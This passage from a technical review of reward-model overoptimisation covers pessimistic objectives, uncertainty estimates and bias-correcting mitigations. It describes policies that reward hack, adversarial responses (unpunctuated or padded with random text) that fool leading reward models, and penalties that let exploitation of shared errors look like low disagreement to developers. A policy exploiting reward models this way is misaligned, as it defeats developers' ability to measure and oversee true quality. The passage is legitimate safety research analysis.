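| 10 | −0.77 to 1.79 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 to 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 to 0.55 | 0.47 |

With 10 comparisons, the pessimistic objective ranks the longer answer lower. With 100, it already ranks the longer answer higher, and with 10,000, pessimism has almost no effect on the bias. The penalty is largest when the data contain little evidence of annotators' preference for length, and it shrinks almost to zero as that evidence accumulates.

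Subtracting the bias from the label reward also shows what remains of the regret guarantee:

true regret = regret under the label reward + c · (average length of π̂ − average length of π*).

More data shrinks the first term but does not change the second. If the chosen policy writes 200 more words than the comparison policy, and each extra 100 words gives a lead of 0.51 points, the second term is about 1 point.

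The same reasoning applies to the other methods. The same annotators labeled all of PEPO's separate parts. If 10,000 of these comparisons are divided among five members, each member's estimate of the lead is typically within 0.05 of 0.51, so even the lowest estimate is far above zero. The theorem for inference-time pessimism holds even when the labels are biased, but the bias is then part of ε, which stops shrinking as data accumulate. A developer who estimated ε from held-out comparisons would measure the distance to the label reward and could find almost no error.

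Labels may also be inconsistent with any single score, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

### What pessimism still prevents

Pessimism can limit how far a policy exploits a length bias. Suppose the reward model gives each range of lengths its own score, and the dataset has 10,000 comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers but only 10 that involve 800-word answers. With these counts, a pessimistic objective would favour 200-word answers over 100-word ones but reject 800-word answers. The policy would still pad its answers, but only to lengths with many comparisons.

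Whether pessimism works depends on the model class. If the score is linear in length, the 10,000 comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers also determine the score of a 1,100-word answer. The pessimistic estimate of the longer answer's lead, 0.47 points per 100 words, becomes 4.7 points for 1,000 extra words, although no annotator has seen an answer that long. The linear method cannot detect this extrapolation because it assumes that the slope stays the same at greater lengths.

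A chi-squared penalty doesn't rely on the features in this way. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the trained policy can be at most 11 times as likely to give a response as the reference policy. An extremely long answer that the reference policy writes once in a million would appear at most 11 times in a million, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty with the same β. But if the reference policy writes 200-word answers half the time, the trained policy could write them all the time under either penalty, since that only doubles their probability.

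### The limits of staying close

A reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to high regret. For example, a model might score every reference response correctly except for one in ten thousand, which is worthless but gets the highest possible score. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average error is at most 0.0001, yet a policy that simply maximises the score would give only the worthless response. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions permit high regret. It also shows that penalising distance from the reference policy does not remove this problem.

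Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how a policy can exploit such errors while barely moving in KL divergence. Suppose one reference response in a trillion has a score that is a million points too high. A policy that gives this response one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference policy gains about 1,000 points of proxy reward. Its KL divergence is

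0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

If a policy changes only one response in 1,000 to exploit a large error in the proxy reward, the true reward hardly changes. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, there are always larger ones to exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a weak enough KL penalty leads to high true reward. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the heavy-tailed failure may be uncommon in current systems. But the light-tailed result doesn't cover a length bias if better answers also tend to be longer, because the errors are then not independent of the true reward.

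The chi-squared divergence of the policy in this example is about 500,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this property into a guarantee. Let κ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's responses, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. If κ is positive, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − κ²)(C − 1))] / κ,

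where both gains are relative to the reference policy. To see why, write the proxy as κ times the true reward plus √(1 − κ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most √(C − 1) standard deviations. With κ = 0.6 and C = 2, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17.

This guarantees improvement even when the reward model is biased. But κ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so a developer needs an anchor to measure it. The guarantee also allows the bias to grow. Suppose quality and length vary independently in the reference policy's responses and contribute equally to the proxy's variance, which makes κ about 0.71. If the chi-squared penalty is strong enough that no response's weight falls to zero, the objective multiplies each response's probability by 1 + (score − average score)/β.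 Average quality and average length then rise by the same number of standard deviations.

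## Does measured uncertainty rise where the policy exploits the reward model?

A conservative objective can restrain a policy only if its uncertainty estimate is high on the responses that optimisation finds. Ensemble disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member shares, and the regret bounds do not cover a bias in the labels. But a reward model may also overrate random text because nobody labelled any, and an uncertainty estimate could in principle be high on such text. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether it is.

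### Disagreement and error in 2022

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Each member started with its own random final layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. They tested the ensembles in active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose the comparisons people label next. If members disagree most on the comparisons the ensemble gets wrong, labeling those should improve it more than labeling random ones. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons and picked the one on which the members disagreed most. The resulting reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on random picks.

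To find out why, they trained an oracle model on all the data and used its predictions to label comparisons for a new ensemble. They could then measure each error as the distance between the ensemble's probability and the oracle's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

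The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. Summaries it gave a 70 per cent chance of winning won about 70 per cent of the time. But an ensemble can be calibrated on average even if its uncertainty doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that different pretraining seeds give more diversity, which fits that explanation. Gleave and Irving tested only summarisation, using summaries from a fixed dataset. A policy trained against the ensemble would produce stranger text, on which disagreement between the members might be more informative.

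### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested that possibility without an ensemble. Their method, AdvPO, uses the last-layer features of one reward model, the list of numbers e that the final layer turns into a score. The uncertainty of a response is

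U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the confidence level and M adds up eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. If the data hold N responses with a feature value of 1, a new response with that value has an uncertainty of about b/√N, and one with a value of 10 has ten times as much. The formula comes from a theorem about infinitely wide networks, so for a real one it is an approximation. It takes one small matrix calculation per response.

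The team used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and sampled the policy's responses every ten steps of reinforcement learning. On both assistant replies and Reddit summaries, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to match the single proxy in total size, tracked the gap less well. On the summaries, its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five such models did not help.

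This is better evidence than a fixed dataset can give, because it comes from the policy's own responses. But the gap and the uncertainty both grow during training, so part of the relationship may reflect only the policy's distance from its starting point. And since the gold model also supplied the labels, the experiment could test only errors that come from limited data.

Bayesian reward models get a similar estimate from a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the most probable values found in training. Weights that can change a lot without harming the fit are uncertain, and so are the scores that depend on them. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied this method to low-rank adapters and tested it with best-of-n sampling. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the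 resulting uncertainty estimates reduced overoptimisation in that setting.

Quantile reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response. According to Hahami and colleagues, Dorka (2024) trains the policy on the lower quantiles of that distribution. A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about a response, rather than that the model has never seen anything like it. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a quantile model can learn a narrow distribution around an inflated score.

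Hahami and colleagues also recommend training on stated confidence where it is available, because ordinary preference labels discard information about doubt. A choice that annotators would make 51 per cent of the time can get the same label as one they would make 99 per cent of the time.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four uncertainty estimators on equal terms: an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, random dropout of features, and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which both rely on a frozen network, did much better when that network had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. With a general-purpose network, they did worse than adapters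 and dropout, which depend less on the starting model.

In *RewardUQ*, all four methods had low calibration errors on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons. The paper's error measure for confidence bounds penalises only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. The paper ranks methods on a separate score, which rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. It did not train any policy against the estimators, so its results don't show how they behave on the policy-induced distribution.

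### Why heads on one network agree far from the data

Heads on a shared network score a response by weighting the same features, so they disagree only where their weights differ. Suppose the comparisons let the heads estimate one feature's weight closely, at 1 point per unit with a standard deviation of 0.02 across heads. A policy that raises the feature by 50 units gains 50 points. The heads' scores then have a standard deviation of 1, so with λ = 0.5 the variance penalty is half a point. The penalized score would keep rising until the policy had raised the feature by 2,500 units. Length could be such a feature, as in the earlier example of a slope learned only from answers of 100 and 200 words.

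If a feature never varied in the data, the comparisons provide no information about its weight, so the heads' disagreement about it depends on how the developer trained them. Weight decay, a common way to prevent overfitting, pulls every weight towards zero, so the feature stops affecting the heads' scores and they agree. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, which keeps the heads different. But the size of their disagreement depends on how widely the developer scattered those starting weights, and may not match the size of the possible error.

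If the shared network gives a strange response almost the same features as an ordinary one, the heads cannot distinguish them, and the last-layer formula and the Bayesian head also give low uncertainty.

Another weakness of AdvPO's matrix M is that it records which responses appeared in the data, not what the comparisons tested. If every labelled pair contained two 200-word answers, M would contain many 200-word answers and U would assign little uncertainty to length, even though no comparison had tested whether length matters. The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* avoids this by building its matrix from the difference between the two responses in each pair.

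All these cases are examples of uncertainty that is too low. The policy exploits an error, and the penalty barely changes.

### Searching for responses that split the reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to find a reward model's errors before a policy does. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy against two reward models, a target and a second one. When the target scores a response above its average for reference responses to the same prompt, the adversary earns

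target score − λ · second score,

with λ usually above 1. Otherwise it earns less than any successful attack would. The adversary therefore learns to write responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

In a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the two proxies differed only in the order of their training data. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scored the response above average while the gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all the test prompts, while a policy trained in the ordinary way against the target, for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on 1.3 per cent. Adv-RM also fooled three leading reward models, with up to 340 billion parameters, more than 80 per cent of the time. These models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the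 middle.

Bukharin and colleagues then measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the reference policy, where disagreement barely predicted quality, and −0.70 on the adversary's responses. They conclude that very high disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality, but that penalising disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

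The second figure, a correlation of −0.70, shows that a second reward model can expose some very bad responses, but not that it will expose the ones an ordinary policy finds. The adversary searched for responses on which the models disagreed, whereas an ordinary policy is optimised only for high scores. The adversary also maximised the same difference that was used to measure disagreement. Since the target's scores were similar in the two sets of responses, a large difference mostly meant that the second model gave the response a low score.

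The adversarial responses are more useful as training data. The team added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an adversarial response as the rejected one and an above-average response from the reference policy as the preferred one. This required no new human labels. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and reinforcement learning against the new reward model ran for three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking appeared.

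A response that both models overrate gives the adversary little reward, so it is unlikely to enter the new training data. When the attack stops working, that shows only that this search no longer finds large disagreements, and both models may still share a bias. The method can also record a good answer as the worse one in a pair, if the target correctly scores an unusual answer highly and the second model does not.

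### When caution blocks improvement

Uncertainty can also be high for new responses that are harmless or better. AdvPO's formula measures only how unusual a response's features are, so a novel, correct proof and a paragraph of nonsense get the same U if their features are equally far from the data. Under UWO with λ = 0.5, an answer that deserves a 1-point lead loses it once the variance of its scores is 2 higher than its rival's. The policy then keeps producing the familiar answer, and this error doesn't show up as reward hacking in the results.

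Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each response separately makes this worse. Such a penalty assumes the worst plausible reward function for every response, although only one reward function can be true. Suppose the data don't show whether people prefer formal or informal answers, and the policy writes half of each. A separate penalty lowers the scores of both halves. But any one reward function that scores the formal answers lower must score the informal ones higher, so the policy's average reward is not in doubt. AdvPO therefore takes the worst case for the policy's average features, measured relative to the average of a set of reference responses. It uses the same form of penalty as the linear method of Zhu and colleagues, with the reference responses as the fixed point.

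The paper proves that this objective is less conservative than a separate penalty for each response. Whether it gives better answers has to be tested experimentally. For the table, GPT-4 and human labellers together judged policies trained on human preferences. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Assistant replies, win / lose | Reddit summaries, win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate last-layer penalty against no penalty | 33.5% / 27% | 50% / 30% |
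| Separate last-layer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5% / 31% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO against separate last-layer penalty | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO against no penalty but with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

Last-layer uncertainty improved the policy even with a separate penalty for each response, and it beat a similarly sized ensemble. AdvPO did better still, but it is both less conservative than the separate penalty and uses reference responses. On the summaries, where the references were good, they accounted for much of its lead, which fell from 57 points to 16 once ordinary training also used them. The results support a less conservative penalty, but they do not show how much of the gain came from the lower conservatism.

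### When the test supplies the disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds a second source of doubt, the spread among human annotators. The method, UARD, gives each action the score

J = average value / [1 + λ(α · model spread + β · annotator spread)],

where the model spread comes from five estimates of the action's long-term value, and α and β weight the two spreads. The experiments use small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. In the grids, an agent looks for a goal worth 10 points and can instead collect a misleading reward at a trap. On the largest grid, UARD cut visits to traps by 93.6 per cent compared with a standard learner, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes.

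Singha's test uses three simulated annotators programmed to disagree at the traps: one gives steady low scores there, one is mildly tempted, and one gives erratic scores. The method also assumes that larger errors in the reward come with larger uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows what a penalty can do when uncertainty is higher where the reward is wrong, but it can't show that this happens in practice. If all the annotators liked long answers, for example, they wouldn't disagree about length, and their disagreement wouldn't reveal the bias.

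In an ablation on the smallest grid, the standard learner made 16.2 trap visits. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without using them in the score left 13.5. Discounting by the model spread alone left 4 visits, discounting by the annotator spread alone left 9, and discounting by both left almost none. Singha attributes the visits that remained under model spread alone partly to "spurious agreement" among the value estimates. UARD avoided nearly all the traps but still did not do the task well. Its average true return on this grid was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard learner.

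The formula would need to be changed for use with a reward model, because dividing by a larger number lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. An uncertain answer with a score of −6 and a divisor of 3 gets −2, which ranks it above an answer with no uncertainty and a score of −3. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers J assumes a positive value, but Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary.

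### Conservative training before online adaptation

Developers can also make the policy itself conservative before training it against the reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this can backfire in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model offline with DPO at three values of β (0.31, 1.0 and 2.38), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version online on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and measured true accuracy against exact answers.

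Reward hacking was measured as the proxy reward divided by its starting value, minus accuracy divided by its starting value, added up over the parts of training where this gap was positive. From the least to the most conservative start, the totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so measured hacking was nearly five times as high for the most conservative start. The average spread of the reward models' scores also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

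Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of responses, that the reward models disagree more about responses in this narrower range, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Their own measurements give this explanation little support. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, was 0.81 to 0.82 at all three settings. Responses from the most conservative policy were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, rather than further from it. The paper also states a proposition that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite.

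The size of the effect is also doubtful. With only three policies, the predicted ranking would occur by chance one time in six. The KL penalty during online training also increased with β, so the policies differed in more than their offline training. The gap was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million for the least conservative policy, which is possible only if a starting value was close to zero. If the first accuracy measurement was zero, for example, the formula would divide later accuracies by about 0.00000012, and an accuracy of 36 per cent would give a gap of roughly −3 million. Such a run would have almost no positive gap to count, however much the policy exploited the reward models.

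The paper gives developers a reason to test whether a conservative starting policy is safer, but only weak evidence that such a policy is more dangerous. It also does not test a conservative objective, because the online reward was the average of the three scores, with no penalty for their spread.

### When the penalty favours shared errors

A disagreement penalty lowers the reward for exploiting errors in only some ensemble members, so it changes which errors the policy learns to exploit. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer equally often. One is sound, one exploits errors in only some members, and one exploits an error that all members share. The table shows how often the trained policy gives each kind of answer at β = 1, first with the ensemble mean as the reward and then with UWO at λ = 0.5.

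| Answer | True reward | Mean score | Variance | Share under mean | Share under UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9% | 21% |
| Overrated by some members | 0 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 21% |
| Overrated by all members | 0 | 3 | 0 | 24% | 58% |

The penalty raises the average true reward from 0.18 to 0.42. But it also more than doubles the share of the answer that all members overrate, and a larger λ would raise that share further, to as much as 73 per cent. The average variance falls from 2.7 to 0.8. A developer who watched only this disagreement might conclude that the policy had mostly stopped exploiting the reward models, even though 79 per cent of its answers still exploited them.

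Low disagreement after training with a penalty is therefore hard to interpret. The uncertainty of the policy's responses stayed stable under AdvPO but rose sharply under ordinary training, and Coste and colleagues found a similar contrast between UWO and the ensemble mean. Both penalties lower uncertainty directly, so it would stay low whether the policy had moved to sound answers or to shared errors. Gold scores improved in both studies, but they cannot be used to detect a bias in human judgement. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need an anchor, such as careful human labels, for the responses the penalised policy produces, including those with high scores and little disagreement.

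## Can a mitigation pass its audit while the bias moves to another feature?

A disagreement penalty can move a policy away from errors that only some reward models make and towards errors that they all make. Similarly, correcting one bias in the reward removes a source of undeserved points but may leave the policy with more of another bias. Lamparth and colleagues observed this bias substitution when they penalised length, and they prove that tests on a fixed set of audit responses cannot rule it out.

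### Why a correction passes its own test

Many published mitigations estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature and subtract that amount from the score. Lamparth and colleagues define the estimate through linear regression. Write f₁, …, f_K for measurable features of a response, such as length, confidence and flattery. On the audit data, find the coefficients g₁, …, g_K for which

g₁·f₁ + … + g_K·f_K

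comes closest to the proxy reward in average squared error. The coefficient g₁ measures the reward's reliance on f₁, and the mitigation is

corrected reward = proxy reward − g₁·f₁.

Repeating the regression on the corrected reward gives a coefficient of exactly zero for f₁ and leaves the others unchanged. The mitigation will therefore always pass an audit that tests for reliance on f₁ in the same data. But the coefficients describe the reward only on those responses. Unless the reward is exactly linear in the features, a regression on the optimised policy's responses would give different coefficients, and the one for f₁ could be large again.

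The subtraction can also strengthen the optimisation. Suppose the proxy reward is 0.5f₁ + f₂ + f₃, where each feature has a variance of 1, f₁ has a correlation of −0.6 with f₂ and −0.4 with f₃, and f₂ and f₃ are uncorrelated. Removing f₁ raises the reward's variance from 1.25 to 2, because f₁ had been cancelling part of the other two features. If the features are normally distributed in the reference policy's responses, the optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is the variance of the reward divided by 2β². At the same β, the corrected reward increases this divergence by 60 per cent. A test that checks only how the reward ranks responses cannot detect a change of scale.

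### Six outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify mitigations by the two changes in their definition of success, which are the change in average true reward and the change in the average of every other spurious feature. Both changes are measured between the policy trained on the original reward and the policy trained on the corrected reward, at the same β. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to average true reward among audit responses that match on all the other listed features.

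| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with drift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would raise the true reward. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, as length often does, so even a small correction can lower the true reward. Developers can often tell which cause applies by measuring the true reward at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the correction.

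In the sixth outcome, the result depends on the audit data, so the same mitigation falls in a different cell of the table when the reliance is estimated on different data. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy reward is f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₁² and the true reward is f₃. If f₁ averages zero in the audit data, the estimated reliance on f₁ is 1. If f₁ averages −1.5, the squared term makes the score mostly fall as f₁ rises, and the estimate is −1.4. Subtracting this negative amount adds a reward for f₁, which helps here because f₁ has a correlation of 0.2 with true quality in the reference policy's responses. At β = 4, the true reward falls by 0.10 when the developer uses the audit data centred on zero and rises by 0.14 with the data centred on −1.5. The effect on true reward changes sign when the average of f₁ passes about −0.35. In 50 simulations of each case, with 100,000 comparisons per simulation,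 the average results closely matched these predictions.

The classification includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. A length correction that also reduced flattery would therefore count as substitution if the true reward fell, although no other bias had replaced length. The classification also excludes changes in features that are partly informative. If longer answers are sometimes better, a flattery correction that made answers far too long would not count as substitution on the basis of length alone.

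### One audit, four policies

In the central theorem, each response has three features. The true reward is f₃ and the proxy reward is f₁ + f₂ + f₃, so f₁ and f₂ are both spurious. In the audit data, the features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression therefore gives a reliance of 1 on each feature, and removing f₁ leaves f₂ + f₃.

Under the reference policy, the features have the same means and variances, but f₁ may be correlated with the other two. Let ρ be its correlation with f₂ and σ its correlation with f₃, while f₂ and f₃ remain uncorrelated. For a normal distribution and a linear reward, the exponential reweighting shifts the means and leaves the variances and correlations unchanged. Each feature's mean shifts by the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β.

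At β = 1, the original reward f₁ + f₂ + f₃ gives

average f₂ = 1 + ρ and average f₃ = 1 + σ.

The corrected reward f₂ + f₃ gives an average of 1 for both, so the correction changes f₂ by −ρ and the true reward by −σ. The table applies this to four reference policies, where d is a small positive number.

| Reference policy | ρ | σ | Change in f₂ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
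| A | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | Success |
| B | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | Success with drift |
| C | 1/2 | d | −1/2 | −d | Substitution |
| D | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | Overcorrection |

The full proof cuts off the reference distributions at a large finite value to keep rewards bounded, which changes the figures slightly but not the outcomes.

After the correction, the optimised policy earns an average true reward of 1 in every case. The correction's effect differs because the original reward worked better with some reference policies than with others. Policy A's responses tend to be worse when f₁ is high, so rewarding f₁ reduced quality and removing it helps. Under policy D, high f₁ tends to go with better responses, so the original reward happened to raise quality.

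The audit results are identical for all four policies because the audit data, the rewards and the correction are the same. The better response in a pair of audit responses scores higher 69.6 per cent of the time under the original reward and 75 per cent under the corrected reward. The correction therefore looks like an improvement even for policies C and D, which it makes worse. Knowing the exact true reward of every audit response would not help the developer detect this, because those values are also the same for all four policies.

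Measuring the targeted feature in the trained policy's responses doesn't distinguish the four cases either, because the average of f₁ falls by exactly 1 in each. A developer who corrected a length bias and then checked that answers had become shorter would see the same result for a success and an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on both policies' responses is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

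Although the example is called substitution, f₂ falls along with f₁ under policy C, so the policy ends up with less of both spurious features. Reversing the correlation to −1/2 would make f₂ rise by 1/2 instead, and the proof would still hold. That version is closer to the case where shorter answers are also more confident. In both versions, the reward's coefficient on f₂ is 1 before and after the correction, so the average of f₂ changes only because the two features are correlated under the reference policy.

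### What the theorem covers

The impossibility result applies to every test that uses only the audit data, including ranking accuracy, win rates between audit responses, calibration, and measures of the distance between two reward functions. Lamparth and colleagues place the main accuracy scores of RewardBench and RewardBench 2 in this class, and also the style-controlled accuracy of RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of finished models, is outside the class because it evaluates policies, but it does not report how the policies' other features have changed.

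The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. There is some evidence that good audit scores can be misleading in practice. Lamparth and colleagues point to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

The proof also holds only if the audit data differ from the reference policy's samples. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each response by exp(reward/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. The weighted averages estimate what each optimised policy would do. If the developer also has true rewards for these responses, they can estimate both changes in the table without training a policy.

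This reweighting works only if the reference policy often produces the responses that the optimised policy favours. For policy D and the original reward, 1,000 reference responses at β = 1 give an estimate about as precise as 18 responses from the optimised policy would. At β = 0.5, it would take about 9 million reference responses to match each response from the optimised policy. No weighting can restore a response that is absent from the sample, such as one with a rare quirk.

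### The same audit with an ensemble

The theorem concerns a single proxy reward, so applying it to ensembles is an inference from its proof. Only the reference policy differs among the four cases. If the ensemble members and the audit responses stay the same, each member gives each response the same score in all four cases. The mean, the minimum, the variance and the correlations between members are therefore identical across the cases, for an ensemble of any size.

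The four outcomes remain possible when the members disagree. Suppose member j gives a response the score

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + uⱼ,

where uⱼ is a private error that is independent of the three features, both in the audit data and in the reference policy's responses. The developer removes f₁ from every member. The ensemble mean is then f₂ + f₃ plus the average private error, and WCO gives f₂ + f₃ plus the lowest private error. UWO gives the same score as the mean, minus a penalty that depends only on the private errors. Each rule therefore adds one term for the features to another for the private errors, and optimisation changes the two distributions independently. The changes in f₂ and the true reward are exactly those in the table.

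In this example, disagreement on the optimised policy's own responses would not reveal the outcome either. Disagreement depends only on the private errors, whose distribution after optimisation is the same for all four policies and doesn't change when the developer removes f₁. A developer who tracked disagreement throughout training could see the same curve for a success as for an overcorrection.

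Afrin and Shihab showed that an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Human labels for the audit responses could reveal that error, but they would not solve the problem here, because the developer already knows the true reward of every audit response. The developer does not know which responses the policy will produce.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in real training runs. They trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested for bias. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback and used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The KL penalty β was 0.02. The team subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every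 100 tokens in the response, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

The table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the highest penalty. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The discrimination score is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

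| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination score | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the team attributes the damage to the penalty rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

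According to the team, a policy under pressure to be brief drops its hedges because hedging takes up words and reward models tend to prefer confident answers. The rise in confidence is small, though, and may not have caused the fall in accuracy. A model that writes less also has less room to work out an answer, which would hurt open questions more than multiple-choice ones. Both explanations count as substitution under the taxonomy, which requires only that another spurious feature changed and the true reward fell.

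The choice of reward model also makes overcorrection plausible. In tests by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised padding in correct answers to maths problems, so the training run may have added a length penalty to a reward model that didn't favour length. The penalty was also a fixed amount, whereas a mitigation under the paper's definition subtracts the reliance estimated from audit data.

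The experiment, reported in a preprint, used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. TriviaQA accuracy measures only part of what users want, and some users may have preferred the shorter answers on other prompts. Still, the mitigation in this run achieved its stated aim and made the model worse at something it could do before.

### Which feature might move next?

The theorem suggests that we could predict drift by finding the features that accompany length in the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and flattery in 14,375 answers by eight language models. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the team used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, the team found that answers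 taking the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95 per cent interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the team found no reliable link between verdict and length.

If a policy's responses follow the same pattern, a length penalty would favour answers that side with the user. But in the GRPO runs, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to a user's wrong opinion. The two measurements cover different kinds of flattery and different models. Developers can use this kind of correlation to decide which features to watch, but not to predict how much those features will change.

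### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to re-test two published corrections on the five reward models from the earlier bias study. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts that curve from the score. The second, the probe method of Fein and colleagues, changes the reward model's internal representation of a response.

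To build a length probe, Fein and colleagues collected a concise and a padded version of each correct answer and recorded the last-layer features of both. Let p be the difference between the two average feature vectors, scaled to length 1, and let h be the features of a new response. The method replaces h with

h − (p·h)·p

before the final layer computes the score. This removes everything in h that lies along the direction p. A similar probe for doubt compares answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure" with plain ones. In the original tests, the method reduced biases about length, doubt and the position of an answer without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Flattery and a preference for particular models' writing styles did not respond well to a single direction.

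In the re-test, the curve-fitting calibration passed the usual audit. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the team pooled responses to all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was negative after the correction for the four newer reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, the correlation after the correction was positive for all five models and larger than before for the four newer ones.

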